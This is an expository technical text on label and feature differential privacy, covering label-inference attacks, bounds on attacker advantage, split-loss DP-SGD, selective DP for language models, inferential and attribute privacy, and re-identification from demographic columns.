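An attacker recovered 86.9 per cent of the training labels from one of these models, even though an ε of 0.1 is a strict guarantee. This does not seem to contradict the guarantee, because the same model correctly predicted 87.6 per cent of test labels, which it had never used. Its accuracy came mostly from the prior and from general patterns, since plain randomised response at that ε produced a model barely better than guessing among ten classes.

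Wu and colleagues also cite a case in which two companies trained a model together, one holding the features and the other the labels. Although label DP at ε = 0.5 protected the messages between them, the company with the features could still score people so that a random positive case ranked above a random negative one 75 per cent of the time.

### Why no ε caps the attacker's accuracy

Lowering ε further would not help. Wu and colleagues prove that, for any ε above zero and any limit below 100 per cent, an attacker can recover more than that share of the labels from some dataset.

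The proof is easy if the attacker knows how features and labels are related in the population. If the features completely determine the label, the attacker gets every label right without looking at the model, so nothing the clinic does to the model can prevent this.

An attacker without that knowledge can learn the relationship from the model. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 beekeepers, who all test positive, and 10,000 other people, who all test negative. The clinic applies randomised response at ε = 0.1, which keeps each true result with probability 52.5 per cent, and releases a model that predicts the more common noisy result in each group. Among the beekeepers, about 5,250 noisy results are positive, with a standard deviation of about 50. The model's prediction for beekeepers is wrong only if this count falls at least five standard deviations below its expected value, which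 happens about three times in ten million. The model therefore almost always gives everyone's true result, although each noisy label reveals almost nothing by itself. The same is true at a smaller ε if the dataset is large enough.

Any model that predicts well on new people will also predict well on the people in its training data.

### A cap on the gain over the best guess

Wu and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's advantage over a baseline. For each person, the baseline attacker knows the features and the true relationship between features and labels in the population, and picks the most likely label, which is the best possible guess that doesn't depend on the training labels. Under $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-label DP,

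$$\text{advantage} \le 1 - \frac{2(1-\delta)}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

This is a different form of the limit that Salem and colleagues cite for membership advantage. It applies here because a model trained with a fixed value in place of Alice's result contains no information about her true result, so a guess based on that model cannot beat the baseline.

| ε (δ = 0) | True yes/no label kept by randomised response | Cap on advantage | Largest gain for a yes/no label at even odds |
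|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 46.2 points | 23.1 points |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.9 points | almost 50 points |

The cap holds for any number of possible labels and any baseline, so it is loose for a yes/no label. The last column uses the tighter replace-one limit for two equally likely values. Randomised response reaches this limit exactly.

The cap explains the CIFAR-10 puzzle. Without privacy, the network that Ghazi and colleagues trained classified about 95 per cent of new images correctly, so the best guess from an image alone is right at least about that often. An attacker who recovers 86.9 per cent of the training labels therefore does worse than someone who makes that guess without seeing them.

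The theorem assumes that each person's label is independent of everyone else's features and labels. That assumption fails for infectious diseases, for relatives who share a genetic condition, and for one person who appears in many records. Suppose 101 patients on a ward were all exposed to the same source, and it is equally likely that all of them are infected or that none is. The clinic publishes their results after randomised response at ε = 0.1. The majority of the noisy results is right about 69 per cent of the time, which is 19 points better than a coin flip and exceeds the theorem's cap of 5 points. Label DP still limits what Alice's own entry reveals, but the other 100 entries also carry information about her result.

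### What the cap means for advertising clicks

Wu and colleagues also tested the attack on a million records from the first day of a public log from the advertising company Criteo. Each record has 39 features and a label for whether the person clicked the ad. About 97 per cent of the labels are "no click", so an attacker who always gave that answer would look successful. To prevent this, they weighted the score so that a correctly guessed click counts about 17 and a correctly guessed "no click" about 0.5. Always giving the same answer then scores 0.5, and a perfect attack scores 1.

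Wu and colleagues estimated the baseline as 0.676, the best score that any of their models reached on new data. The attack scored only slightly above the baseline at ε = 8 and below it at ε = 2 or less, where its ordinary accuracy was still about 97 per cent. The theoretical cap on the gain over the baseline is 99.9 points at ε = 8 and 76 points at ε = 2. Part of the gap between the caps and the results arises because no attack can gain more than 32 points over a baseline of 0.676. Wu and colleagues suspect that a better attack or tighter privacy accounting would close some of the rest.

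Kalemaj and colleagues later tried a different test on Criteo data. Their attacker sees a label and must decide whether it is real or generated by another model. They convert the attacker's success into the smallest ε consistent with it. This was between 1.3 and 1.5 for models trained at ε = 8, and between 1.3 and 1.6 for models trained without protection. Because the test finds so little leakage even in unprotected models, it provides little evidence about how well ε = 8 protects anyone.

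The small measured leakage also came with poor models. Wu and colleagues scored predictions by log loss, which is lower for better-calibrated probabilities. Predicting a 3 per cent chance of a click for everyone gave 0.135, and the best unprotected model gave 0.123. No label-DP method beat 0.135 at ε = 2 or less. Plain randomised response at ε = 2 flips 12 per cent of labels, and real clicks are so rare that about four in five recorded clicks are then false. Some methods became useful at ε = 4, where the cap is 96 points. No method tested on this dataset gave both a useful model and a cap low enough to reassure a user.

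### Hiding labels in groups

Advertising systems have also hidden labels by grouping people and reporting only the share in each group who bought something. This adds no noise and gives no differential privacy guarantee. If the clinic reported its results in random groups of ten, about a quarter of the groups would contain no positive result, which would reveal that everyone in them tested negative.

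In *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024) compared grouping with randomised response using two measures of privacy. The first is the attacker's average gain over someone who knows only the features. The second is the ratio between the attacker's beliefs before and after the release, which picks up rare but severe exposures. Models trained on randomised labels matched or beat models trained on group shares at all or most levels of privacy under both measures.

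Busa-Fekete and colleagues use as their example a Chrome feature that added some noise to its reports of purchases made after advert clicks. Lin (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, announced that Chrome would drop the feature because the browser was keeping third-party cookies, which already allow such tracking. In June 2026 about a fifth of page loads still used the feature, and Lin proposed removing its code in Chrome 152. The Chrome team now supports a shared standard, W3C's draft *Attribution Level 1* (2026), in which a trusted service combines data about many people and adds noise to the totals.

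### Whether releasing the features is the loss

*On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy*, a 2021 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, drew a harsher conclusion from the prediction attack. It argues that label DP is much weaker than it appears because an attacker can use the public features to remove the noise from the labels. The paper relates the loss of privacy to Jeffreys' divergence, which measures how differently the features are distributed among people with positive and negative labels. A larger difference improves the model but makes the labels less private.

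Suppose 13 per cent of patients test positive, and Alice's combination of age, postcode and occupation is 20 times as common among positives as among negatives. By Bayes' rule, someone who knows that ratio and learns her features raises their estimate that she is positive from 13 to 75 per cent. A noisy "positive" label at ε = 0.1 then raises it to 77 per cent, and label DP limits only this second increase.

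Wu and colleagues reply that the first 62 points are not a privacy violation, because they come from a general pattern and not from Alice's own result. The disagreement is over what the attacker had before the release. An advertising company that itself logged the page and the advert already has the features, so the advantage over the baseline is the right measure of what releasing the labels added. If the clinic publishes its patients' features along with noisy results, the attacker gets the 62 points from the publication too, so the clinic should count them.

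Later work does not take the features as given. In *Label Differential Privacy and Private Training Data Release* (2023), Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues treat them as dependent on the private label and therefore able to reveal it. Their mechanism replaces some training records with synthetic ones, and they find that it gives a much better trade-off between privacy and accuracy when the synthetic records are realistic.

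### When the attacker does not know the features

Most people who download the clinic's model do not have a list of its patients' ages, postcodes and occupations. Wu and colleagues show that when an attacker lacks these features, full differential privacy, which protects the whole record, protects the labels better than label DP does, even if the features are not sensitive.

Without the features, the attacker's best guess is the most common label. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, that guess is right 10 per cent of the time, whereas an attacker who has the images can be right more than 80 per cent of the time. Label DP does not prevent the model from revealing its training images, so at any ε, an attacker who reconstructs the images can run the model on them to reach that higher accuracy.

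Full differential privacy limits that entire increase. If the records are independent, Wu and colleagues' cap applies again, now starting from the 10 per cent baseline, so the attacker is right at most 15 per cent of the time at ε = 0.1 and 56 per cent at ε = 1. The formula from Kulynych and colleagues lowers the limit at ε = 1 to 27 per cent.

The benefit disappears for anyone whose features the attacker already knows, because the attacker can enter those features into a fully private model as easily as into a label-private one.

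## Protecting chosen features

Label DP suits a secret that is one known entry in every record, but many secrets don't fit that description. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe a company that trains an image generator on photographs of cars and must never reproduce a real licence plate. If the company blurs every plate before training, the generator will draw cars with blurred plates. If it trains with full differential privacy, the noise has to hide the car and the street as well as the plate, and the pictures get much worse. Feature differential privacy (feature DP) hides only the plate and lets the model memorise everything else.

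### Records that share a public part

The definition starts from a function Ψ that extracts the public part of a record. For a photograph $x$, Ψ(x) could be the same photograph with the plate blurred. For Alice's record at the clinic, it could be her age, postcode and occupation. In the replace-one form, two datasets $D$ and $D'$ are neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one record, and the two differing records $x$ and $x'$ have the same public part, Ψ(x) = Ψ(x′). A mechanism $M$ satisfies the guarantee with trade-off function $f$ if, for all such neighbours and every set $S$ of outputs,

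$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le 1 - f\big(\Pr[M(D') \in S]\big).$$

With a pair (ε, δ) in place of $f$, this is the usual inequality for differential privacy.

If Ψ reveals nothing, all records have the same public part, and the definition becomes ordinary replace-one differential privacy. If Ψ returns the whole record, no two different records can be neighbours, so the guarantee protects nothing. Label DP is the case where Ψ returns everything except the label. Because Ψ is a function of the record, the private part can be in a different place in each record, as licence plates are in photographs.

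Adding anything to Ψ makes training easier but weakens the protection, so a developer has a motive to add too much. Mahloujifar and colleagues write that the privacy requirements determine Ψ and that it is not a design choice.

### Why the add/remove form needs a simulator

Suppose the clinic publishes a list of its patients' ages, postcodes and occupations, along with the number of positive test results plus Laplace noise of scale 1. The list reveals the number of patients, so the release cannot satisfy the ordinary add/remove definition. A fair comparison would keep Alice's entry in the public list and remove only her test result, but the clinic's mechanism cannot run on that input because it requires a result for every patient.

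The add/remove form of feature DP therefore compares the real output with that of a simulator, which works from everyone else's records and Alice's public part. The mechanism satisfies the guarantee if one simulator exists such that, for every dataset $D$, every additional record $x$ and every set $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D \cup \{x\}) \in S] \le 1 - f\big(\Pr[\mathrm{sim}(D, \Psi(x)) \in S]\big),$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. If a procedure that never saw Alice's result can produce nearly the same outputs, the real output cannot reveal much about her result. Cryptographers have long defined secrecy in this way.

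For the clinic's release, the simulator can print all 1,000 public lines, count the positives among the other 999 patients, add one half, and add the Laplace noise. If the others include 129 positives, the simulated count is centred on 129.5. The real count is centred on 130 if Alice is positive and 129 if she is negative, so the two centres are 0.5 apart either way and ε is 0.5. Under the replace-one form, changing her result moves the count by 1, so the same release has an ε of 1.

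That gap is the largest possible. Converting an add/remove guarantee to a replace-one guarantee doubles ε and increases δ by the same amount as in ordinary differential privacy, with the simulator as the intermediate step. If the add/remove guarantee has a general trade-off function $f$, the replace-one guarantee has trade-off function $f(1 - f(\alpha))$. Converting from replace-one to add/remove leaves the parameters unchanged.

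Ordinary add/remove differential privacy implies the add/remove form of feature DP for any Ψ, with the same parameters. This is because the simulator can ignore Alice's public part and run the mechanism on the other records. A model trained with DP-SGD therefore satisfies feature DP. Guarantees for successive releases combine as they do in ordinary differential privacy, since one simulator's output can be used as input to the next.

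### What an attacker can still infer

Mahloujifar and colleagues state the threat as a game:

1. The attacker chooses all the other records, a value $u$ for the target's public part, and a probability distribution over possible records.
2. The challenger draws the target's record from that distribution, restricted to records with public part $u$.
3. The challenger runs the mechanism on the other records plus this one and shows the attacker the output.
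4. The attacker names a record, and wins if it lies within a chosen distance of the true one.

Let $b$ be the chance that the best single guess wins, given $u$ but not the output. Under the add/remove form of feature DP, the attacker wins with probability at most $1 - f(b)$. The proof follows that of Kulynych and colleagues, but uses the simulator's output in place of a run without Alice.

The cap has the same form as theirs, but its baseline already includes the public part. If Alice's public part leaves even odds on her result, the clinic's release with ε = 0.5 caps the attacker at 69.7 per cent, and the best attack on the noisy count reaches exactly that cap. The replace-one value, ε = 1, gives a cap of 73.1 per cent.

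As before, the cap depends heavily on the baseline. If a plate has 17.6 million equally likely combinations of letters and digits, ε = 8 caps the chance of recovering it at about 0.02 per cent. If a witness remembers all but the last two digits, the cap rises to about 97 per cent.

At the same ε, feature DP and ordinary differential privacy place the same limit on an attacker who knows the public part. Mahloujifar and colleagues rely on this when they plot the two together, and they note that the comparison is relevant only for attribute inference. Feature DP does not limit membership inference, because the public part may identify the person.

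### Splitting the loss

DP-SGD cannot use public features directly, because each record's gradient mixes public and private information. Mahloujifar and colleagues separate them by choosing a second loss $\ell'$ that depends only on the public part and roughly predicts the true loss $\ell$. The total loss of a model with parameters θ is then

$$\sum_x \ell(x,\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_x \big[\ell(x,\theta) - \ell'(\Psi(x),\theta)\big]}_{\text{private}} + \underbrace{\sum_x \ell'(\Psi(x),\theta)}_{\text{public}} .$$

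The minimum is the same as before, but only the private sum needs noise. Each training step works as follows:

1. Include each record in a private batch with a small fixed probability, and compute the gradient of its private loss.
2. Clip those gradients and add Gaussian noise scaled to the clipping length.
3. Draw a separate public batch, and compute the gradient of the public loss without clipping or noise.
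4. Add the two gradients and move the model's parameters.

The better the public loss predicts the true one, the smaller the private gradients, and the less noise the same guarantee needs. Multi-class logistic regression under label DP shows the saving exactly. If the model predicts one of $K$ diagnoses from public entries $x$, with a weight vector $w_k$ for each diagnosis, the loss for a patient with diagnosis $y$ is

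$$\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{w_k \cdot x} \;-\; w_y \cdot x .$$

The first term does not involve the diagnosis, so it can serve as the public loss. If $x$ has length at most 1, the gradient of the whole loss can have length up to √2, while the gradient of the private term has length at most 1. The same guarantee therefore needs about 30 per cent less noise.

A developer may also train on the public loss alone for any number of steps beforehand, at no cost in ε.

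### Why the two batches must be separate

Random batches strengthen DP-SGD's privacy guarantee because an attacker cannot tell whether Alice's record was used in a given step. If a mechanism has ε = 1 under add/remove, running it on a random 1 per cent of the records lowers ε to about 0.017. This benefit can disappear when a step also uses public information without adding noise to it.

Suppose the clinic picks each patient with probability 1 per cent and publishes the public entries of everyone it picked, along with their test results after randomised response, which keeps the true result 73.1 per cent of the time. If the line for a 47-year-old beekeeper appears, the attacker knows that the clinic picked Alice. The line shows a positive result with probability 0.01 × 0.731 if she is positive and 0.01 × 0.269 if she is negative. The 0.01 cancels, so the ratio of these probabilities is $e$,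 the same as if the clinic had published every patient's line. Mahloujifar and colleagues use a similar mechanism to prove that random sampling does not strengthen feature DP in general.

If a training step used one batch for both gradients, the exact public gradient could reveal Alice's presence in the same way. With a separate public batch, the public gradient reveals nothing about who is in the private batch. Each step then has the same ε as an ordinary DP-SGD step with the same noise and sampling probability, so existing privacy accountants work without changes. This also settles whether random batches could help with label DP, a question that Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues left open in their 2021 work.

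### Results on tables and images

Purchase100 is a shopping dataset with 600 numerical features and 100 labels. Mahloujifar and colleagues treated 100 features and the label as public. To compute the public loss, they replaced the 500 private features with random noise. The split-loss algorithm was 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DP-SGD. It reached 24.2 per cent accuracy at ε = 4 and 46.8 per cent at ε = 8. Training first on the public features and then running ordinary DP-SGD on all the features reached 9.2 and 24.6 per cent at the same values of ε.

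Feature DP helped less on a sample of 40,000 Criteo advertising records, where the label and the 13 numerical features were public and the 27 categorical features were private. Accuracy reached up to 74 per cent with the private features alone and up to 75 per cent with all features, so the public features added little. Ten passes over the public features followed by ordinary DP-SGD worked better than the split-loss algorithm. Treating the label as public is also odd for advertising, because the label records the click, which is usually what needs protection.

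The image experiments used diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The models were trained on animal faces (AFHQ) and bedrooms (LSUN), and the public part of each picture was a blurred copy. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Training method | Animal faces, ε = 8 | Bedrooms, ε = 0.5 |
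|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 25.2 | 26.5 |
| Blurred pictures only | 149.1 | 264.2 |
| Full differential privacy | 286.7 | severe colour distortion |
| Feature DP: blurred pictures, then DP-SGD | 115.5 | 42.4 |
| Feature DP: blurred pictures, then split loss | 101.9 | 43.2 |

On animal faces, full differential privacy (DP) did worse than training on blurred pictures alone, which uses no privacy budget under feature DP. The feature DP models generated recognisable but pixelated animals. The generated bedroom pictures were sharp at a much smaller ε, which Mahloujifar and colleagues attribute to the 3 million training images and batches of 16,384.

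Most of the gain on images came from treating the blurred copies as public. The split loss helped slightly on animal faces but not on bedrooms. The researchers also filtered out blurry samples from that method's output. The full-privacy models were trained from scratch, so the gap would probably be smaller for a developer who can first train on unrelated public images. The experiments don't show that blurring is a safe choice of Ψ, and Mahloujifar and colleagues advise against copying their public features.

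### Advertising and other tables with some private columns

Advertising data divides more naturally into known and sensitive information. The company that shows an advert knows the website and the time of day, but whether the viewer once put the product in a basket on another site is sensitive, and so is whether they buy it. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (Chua, Cui et al., 2024) defines neighbours as datasets that differ in the sensitive features and label of one example. This is the replace-one form of feature DP, with the other columns as Ψ.

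The Hybrid method has two phases. The first drops the sensitive features, applies randomised response to the labels and trains part of the model with ordinary software. The second trains the whole model with DP-SGD. The first phase receives 60 per cent of ε, up to 3, so a total of 2 splits into 1.2 and 0.8, and a total of 8 into 3 and 5. On two public Criteo datasets and records from a commercial app store, Hybrid outperformed DP-SGD on all features and randomised response without the sensitive features over a wide range of ε. The gap was wider from ε = 3 upwards.

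These were offline tests on logged data. Criteo does not publish what its columns mean, so the researchers chose the sensitive ones arbitrarily. They were motivated by the planned end of third-party cookies, which Chrome has since abandoned. Full protection may also cause only a small loss of accuracy. In *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD*, the share of click and non-click pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order rose from 19.4 to 22.5 per cent at ε = 0.5.

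Shen, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Classification with Partially Private Features*, avoid gradients when the label is public and only some features are private. They adapt boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. In each round they train one classifier on the public features without noise, and generate another for the private features at random, without looking at the data. They add Laplace noise only to the random classifier's measured accuracy, then keep whichever classifier's accuracy is further from 50 per cent, since the answers of a classifier that is usually wrong can be reversed. On several datasets, the combined classifier beat both logistic regression on the public features and differentially private logistic regression on all of them.

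*Private Learning with Public Features* (Krichene, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2023) studies recommendation systems, where descriptions of films are public but facts about viewers are not. Its guarantee assumes an attacker may know every film's director and genre, but protects the list of films each person watched. It is therefore stronger than feature DP, which would let that list leak if the film columns were public.

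In theory, hiding a feature with many possible values need not add much more error than hiding a yes/no feature. Earlier error bounds for training with such features grew with the square root of the number of possible values, so going from 10 diagnosis codes to 1,000 multiplied the bound by 10. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *On Convex Optimization with Semi-Sensitive Features*, prove a bound that grows with the fourth root of the logarithm of that number, so the same change multiplies it by about 1.3. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each person's private value and uses ε only when those distributions give an inaccurate gradient. The result covers convex losses, such as that of logistic regression, but not neural networks.

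### Partial DP: a price for each attribute

Feature DP needs a clear line between public and private entries. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduces partial DP, which protects every entry and lets ε depend on how much of the record changes. In its per-attribute version, if ε is $\varepsilon_0$ for a change to one entry, it is $k\varepsilon_0$ for a change to $k$ entries. If the clinic publishes separate statistics on each of its four columns, each with ε = 1, then ε is 1 for Alice's test result and 4 for her whole record. If ε is infinite for changes to the public entries, partial DP becomes the replace-one form of feature DP.

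Ghazi and colleagues apply this to the 2020 census redistricting data. At δ = 0.000001, ε is 13.8 for a person's whole record, but 7.85 if only race and ethnicity can change. The second guarantee is stronger, but it still allows an output to be about 2,600 times as likely under one answer as under another.

Partial DP gives no additional protection against membership inference, which depends on all of a person's entries at once. Its protection is also weaker for a fact that appears in many entries. For example, if each entry is a person's location at a different hour, the $\varepsilon$ for their home address is many times $\varepsilon_0$.

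### Selective DP: secrets scattered through text

In text, a secret may be a few words in a long message. *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2021) uses a policy function, which can be a simple search pattern or a neural network, to mark the sensitive words. Training then applies ordinary updates to unmarked words and DP-SGD updates to marked ones. A test on Wikipedia articles treated every digit as secret, which covered 2.8 per cent of the text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, was 61 without privacy, 306 with DP-SGD at ε = 4.89, and 160 with selective DP at ε = 4.91. On simulated customer-service chats, where 18.3 per cent of the text was sensitive, the advantage was smaller, with a perplexity of 10.4 for selective DP and 11.8 for DP-SGD.

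The reported ε of 4.91 is probably too low. The noise in that experiment had a standard deviation of half the clipping length. With that much noise, a single step on a record that the attacker knows is in the batch already gives ε ≈ 9 at the same δ, so 4.91 must rely on random batches to hide which records were used. But the method also makes exact updates on unmarked words from the same batch, and random batches can fail to help in that case. The formal definition also lets neighbouring records differ in their unmarked words, which exact updates cannot hide. The guarantee makes sense only if those words are the same in both records, as in feature DP.

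A later method from the same group avoids the batch problem. It first fine-tunes a model on text with the marked words removed, then fine-tunes it again on the original text with DP-SGD. With the language model GPT-2 and about a third of the words marked, perplexity was 25.6 at ε ≈ 2.5, compared with 38.7 after the first stage alone and 27.1 for DP-SGD on everything at a similar ε.

More recent work changes how training treats sensitive words. Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs*, multiply the loss on other words by about 0.2, so that the sensitive ones make up about half of each gradient, then clip and add noise as usual. They report about 90 per cent less training time than a strong DP-SGD method, with comparable protection for secrets planted in the data. Their accounting is for whole records under add/remove adjacency, but covers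 only the noisy phase. They also suggest running that phase on a model already trained without privacy, in which case ε does not cover what the model learned earlier. *SA-ADP* (2025) uses a language model to find personal information, scores how sensitive each item is and allocates noise to match. All these methods depend on the detector finding every secret.

### Inferential privacy: when entries give each other away

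Suppose a clinic's records contain a diagnosis and a prescribed drug, and each drug treats only one disease. A mechanism that publishes every patient's drug and doesn't use the diagnosis satisfies feature DP for the diagnosis with ε = 0, yet anyone can infer the diagnosis from the drug. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues still holds, because its baseline, the success rate of guessing the diagnosis from the drug, is already 100 per cent.

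For this reason, Aliakbarpour, Chaudhuri and colleagues warn in *Enhancing Feature-Specific Data Protection via Bayesian Coordinate Differential Privacy* (2024) that a separate ε for each feature can be misleading. Their definition limits how far the output can change the odds on one feature, given how features are related in the population. In the drug example, protecting the diagnosis would then require equal protection for the drug. They provide methods for averages and linear regression under local differential privacy.

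The same idea applies to links between people. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2016) defines a mechanism as ν-inferentially private if no output can multiply the odds between two possible values of a person's data by more than $e^{\nu}$. If everyone's data are independent, ν equals ε. For identical twins in one database it is 2ε, and for $n$ people with identical data it can reach $n\varepsilon$. For the ward of 101 patients who are either all infected or all healthy, ν can reach 10.1 at ε = 0.1. When the links are weak, ν stays within a constant multiple of ε.

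*Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect*, a 2025 paper on correlated data, describes the common remedy of choosing a stricter ε based on the strength of the correlations. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues object to treating every correlation as a privacy leak, and regard the announcement of an outbreak much as Kifer and colleagues regard the research on smoking. An organisation that wants inferential privacy must also state how people or features are related, and the guarantee may fail if that description is wrong. Mahloujifar and colleagues say they know of no training algorithm that satisfies inferential privacy while using public features.

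### Attribute privacy: secrets about the whole dataset

Attribute privacy, as defined in *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020), hides a property of an entire dataset, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease. Despite its name, it does not protect Alice's attributes. An insurer might use it to hide how many of its customers are women, which the prices quoted by its model could reveal. The term is easy to confuse with "attribute DP", an older name for the per-attribute version of partial DP.

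Differential privacy is designed to allow the release of such totals, as in the clinic's noisy count. To hide whether it had 130 or 200 positive results at ε = 1, the clinic would need Laplace noise of scale 70 instead of 1, which would make the count almost useless.

Zhang and colleagues define two versions of attribute privacy. Dataset attribute privacy protects a fact about the records themselves, such as a hospital's own rate of a disease when the national rate is public. Distributional attribute privacy protects a fact about the process that produced the records, such as the true effectiveness of a drug in a company's trials. Both require the organisation to list the facts to hide and the distributions that the data could come from. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) relaxes the distributional version, so that the organisation needs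 to know those distributions only for the facts it wants to hide.

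## When a public feature identifies the person

Feature DP and label DP both let the public part of a record leak in full. If a company trains on photographs of cars and treats only the number plates as private, the rest of each picture is public. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that if one of the cars is a Batmobile, people can probably name its owner without seeing the plate. The guarantee still protects the plate, but it cannot hide that this person's car was in the training data.

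### Why no value of ε hides membership

A membership attacker has to decide whether the clinic used Alice's record. A guarantee limits that attacker only if it forces the outputs with and without her record to be similar, and neither form of feature DP does so:

1. In the replace-one form, neighbouring datasets contain the same public parts. Moving from neighbour to neighbour can change test results, but never the list of ages, postcodes and occupations. No chain of neighbours leads from a dataset with a 47-year-old beekeeper to one without.
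2. In the add/remove form, the simulator that stands in for the dataset without Alice still receives her public part, so both sides of the comparison include a 47-year-old beekeeper.
3. Suppose a mechanism publishes the public part of every record and ignores the test results. Its output is the same on both sides of every comparison that the definition makes, so it satisfies both forms with ε = 0 and δ = 0.
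4. An attacker who has Alice's record looks for her line in the published list. Every patient has a line there, and an outsider seems to have one only by sharing it with a patient. If that happens to 5 per cent of outsiders, the attacker's membership advantage is 0.95.

Under ordinary differential privacy, ε = δ = 0 would make that advantage 0. Label DP has the same gap, and the published line is longer because it contains everything except the label.

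Few organisations would publish such a list, but training can leak the same information less visibly. Feature DP allows any amount of noise-free training on the public part. How much the resulting model reveals about who was in the data depends on how much it memorises, which the reported ε does not measure.

Some protection remains among people who share a public part. Suppose the list contains one 47-year-old beekeeper, and the attacker knows that $k$ people fit the description and are equally likely to be the patient. Exchanging one of these people for another gives a neighbouring dataset, so under the replace-one form with δ = 0 the attacker's belief that the line is Alice's can rise to at most

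$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + k - 1}.$$

With ten equally likely candidates and ε = 1, an attacker's chance of picking the right one rises from 10 per cent to at most 23 per cent. If only one candidate is possible, the chance is 100 per cent at any ε.

### Three versions of the clinic

In the first version, Alice is the only 47-year-old beekeeper in her postcode. The clinic publishes its public columns along with a noisy count of positive results at ε = 1. Anyone who knows Alice can tell that she is a patient. The noise in the count still protects her result, but her attendance is no longer secret. That may matter little at a general clinic and a great deal at one that treats addiction.

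In the second version, the clinic keeps a registry of people with one disease and treats the diagnosis as the private part of each record, at ε = 0.1. The guarantee makes it hard to tell Alice's record with the diagnosis from the same record without it. But everyone in the registry has the diagnosis, so an attacker who finds her record knows that she has the disease. The attacker's baseline accuracy is already 100 per cent, so limiting the gain over that baseline doesn't protect her.

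Full differential privacy does help here. If the attacker initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Alice is in the registry, an add/remove guarantee with ε = 1 limits that to at most 12.5 per cent after the release, provided the clinic does not also publish the registry's exact size. The problem also appears in weaker forms. If nine in ten participants in a study are ill and the rest are healthy controls, finding Alice's line makes it 90 per cent likely that she is ill.

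In the third version, the clinic's own public columns narrow Alice's diagnosis from 100 equally likely codes to a few. Every row of the table applies the formula from Kulynych and colleagues to the same mechanism at ε = 1.

| Diagnoses still likely, given the public part | Best guess from the public part alone | Cap at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 5% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 20% | 54.4% |
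| 2 | 50% | 81.6% |

In the last row, 49 points of the attacker's possible gain come from the public part and up to 31.6 from the noisy output. Adding noise reduces only the second number, so it cannot bring the attacker's figure below 50 per cent. To hold the figure to 55 per cent, the clinic would need an ε of about 0.1, which means about ten times as much Laplace noise.

### Is the protection for attributes equal?

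Mahloujifar and colleagues write that feature DP and full differential privacy with the same parameters protect equally well against attribute inference. This is true for an attacker who knows the public part of the target's record from the start.

Now suppose the attacker knows the other 999 patients and knows that Alice is the last one, but doesn't know her occupation. Her diagnosis is one of 100 equally likely codes. Under full differential privacy at ε = 1, the attacker can name it with probability at most 2.7 per cent. Under feature DP at the same ε, the release may include the public columns. The attacker can then pick out Alice's row as the only unfamiliar one and see that she is a beekeeper. That leaves two likely codes and raises the cap to 81.6 per cent, about 30 times as high.

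The claim of equal protection holds only if the attacker would have known the public part anyway. Wu and colleagues found the same condition for label DP, where an attacker who doesn't already have the features gains a lot from a model that leaks them.

This condition is stricter than it sounds, because a column can look harmless even when the attacker does not have its value for this particular person. Alice's age and postcode may be on an electoral roll and her occupation on her website, but the dates of her clinic visits probably appear nowhere else.

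### How few columns it takes

The public part of a record identifies someone if few people share it and the attacker has a list that pairs the same columns with names. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) showed how easily both can happen. At the time, 44 US states had laws requiring the collection of hospital data. These records left out names and addresses but often included ZIP code, gender and date of birth. Sweeney paid 20 dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had those three columns next to names and addresses. Matching the two tables links names to diagnoses. According to Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, she found the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of the state, this way.

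Three columns are enough because Cambridge's five ZIP codes, two genders and 100 years of birth dates gave 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters. If the voters were spread evenly over the combinations, about 86 per cent would have one to themselves. Sweeney estimated from 1990 census figures that the three columns were likely to make 87 per cent of Americans unique. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate with 2000 census data and got 63 per cent.

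Sweeney's team later tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had published their DNA and health information without their names. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that 579 of them had given their ZIP code, gender and date of birth. The team named 241 of these, or 42 per cent, and 97 per cent of the names were correct, counting nicknames as matches. Many of the others were probably just as distinctive, but to name them an attacker also needs a public list that includes them.

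With more columns, almost everyone is unique. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98 per cent of Americans in any dataset. Their model addresses a common defence of anonymised samples, that a record unique in the sample may also fit someone outside it. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) points out that this defence also fails if an attacker knows that a person is in the sample and knows the facts that make them unique there, because those facts then identify the person's record.

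Small demonstrations can also exaggerate the danger, so a test on a few dozen patients is weak evidence about a whole city. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, divide one by the number of people who share each person's details, then average the results to measure success. If four people share the same details, each has a 25 per cent chance of a correct match. Their law predicts how this average falls as the population grows. A technique that is right 99 per cent of the time among 100 people and 80 per cent among 1,000 would be right about 21 per cent of the time among 10,000.

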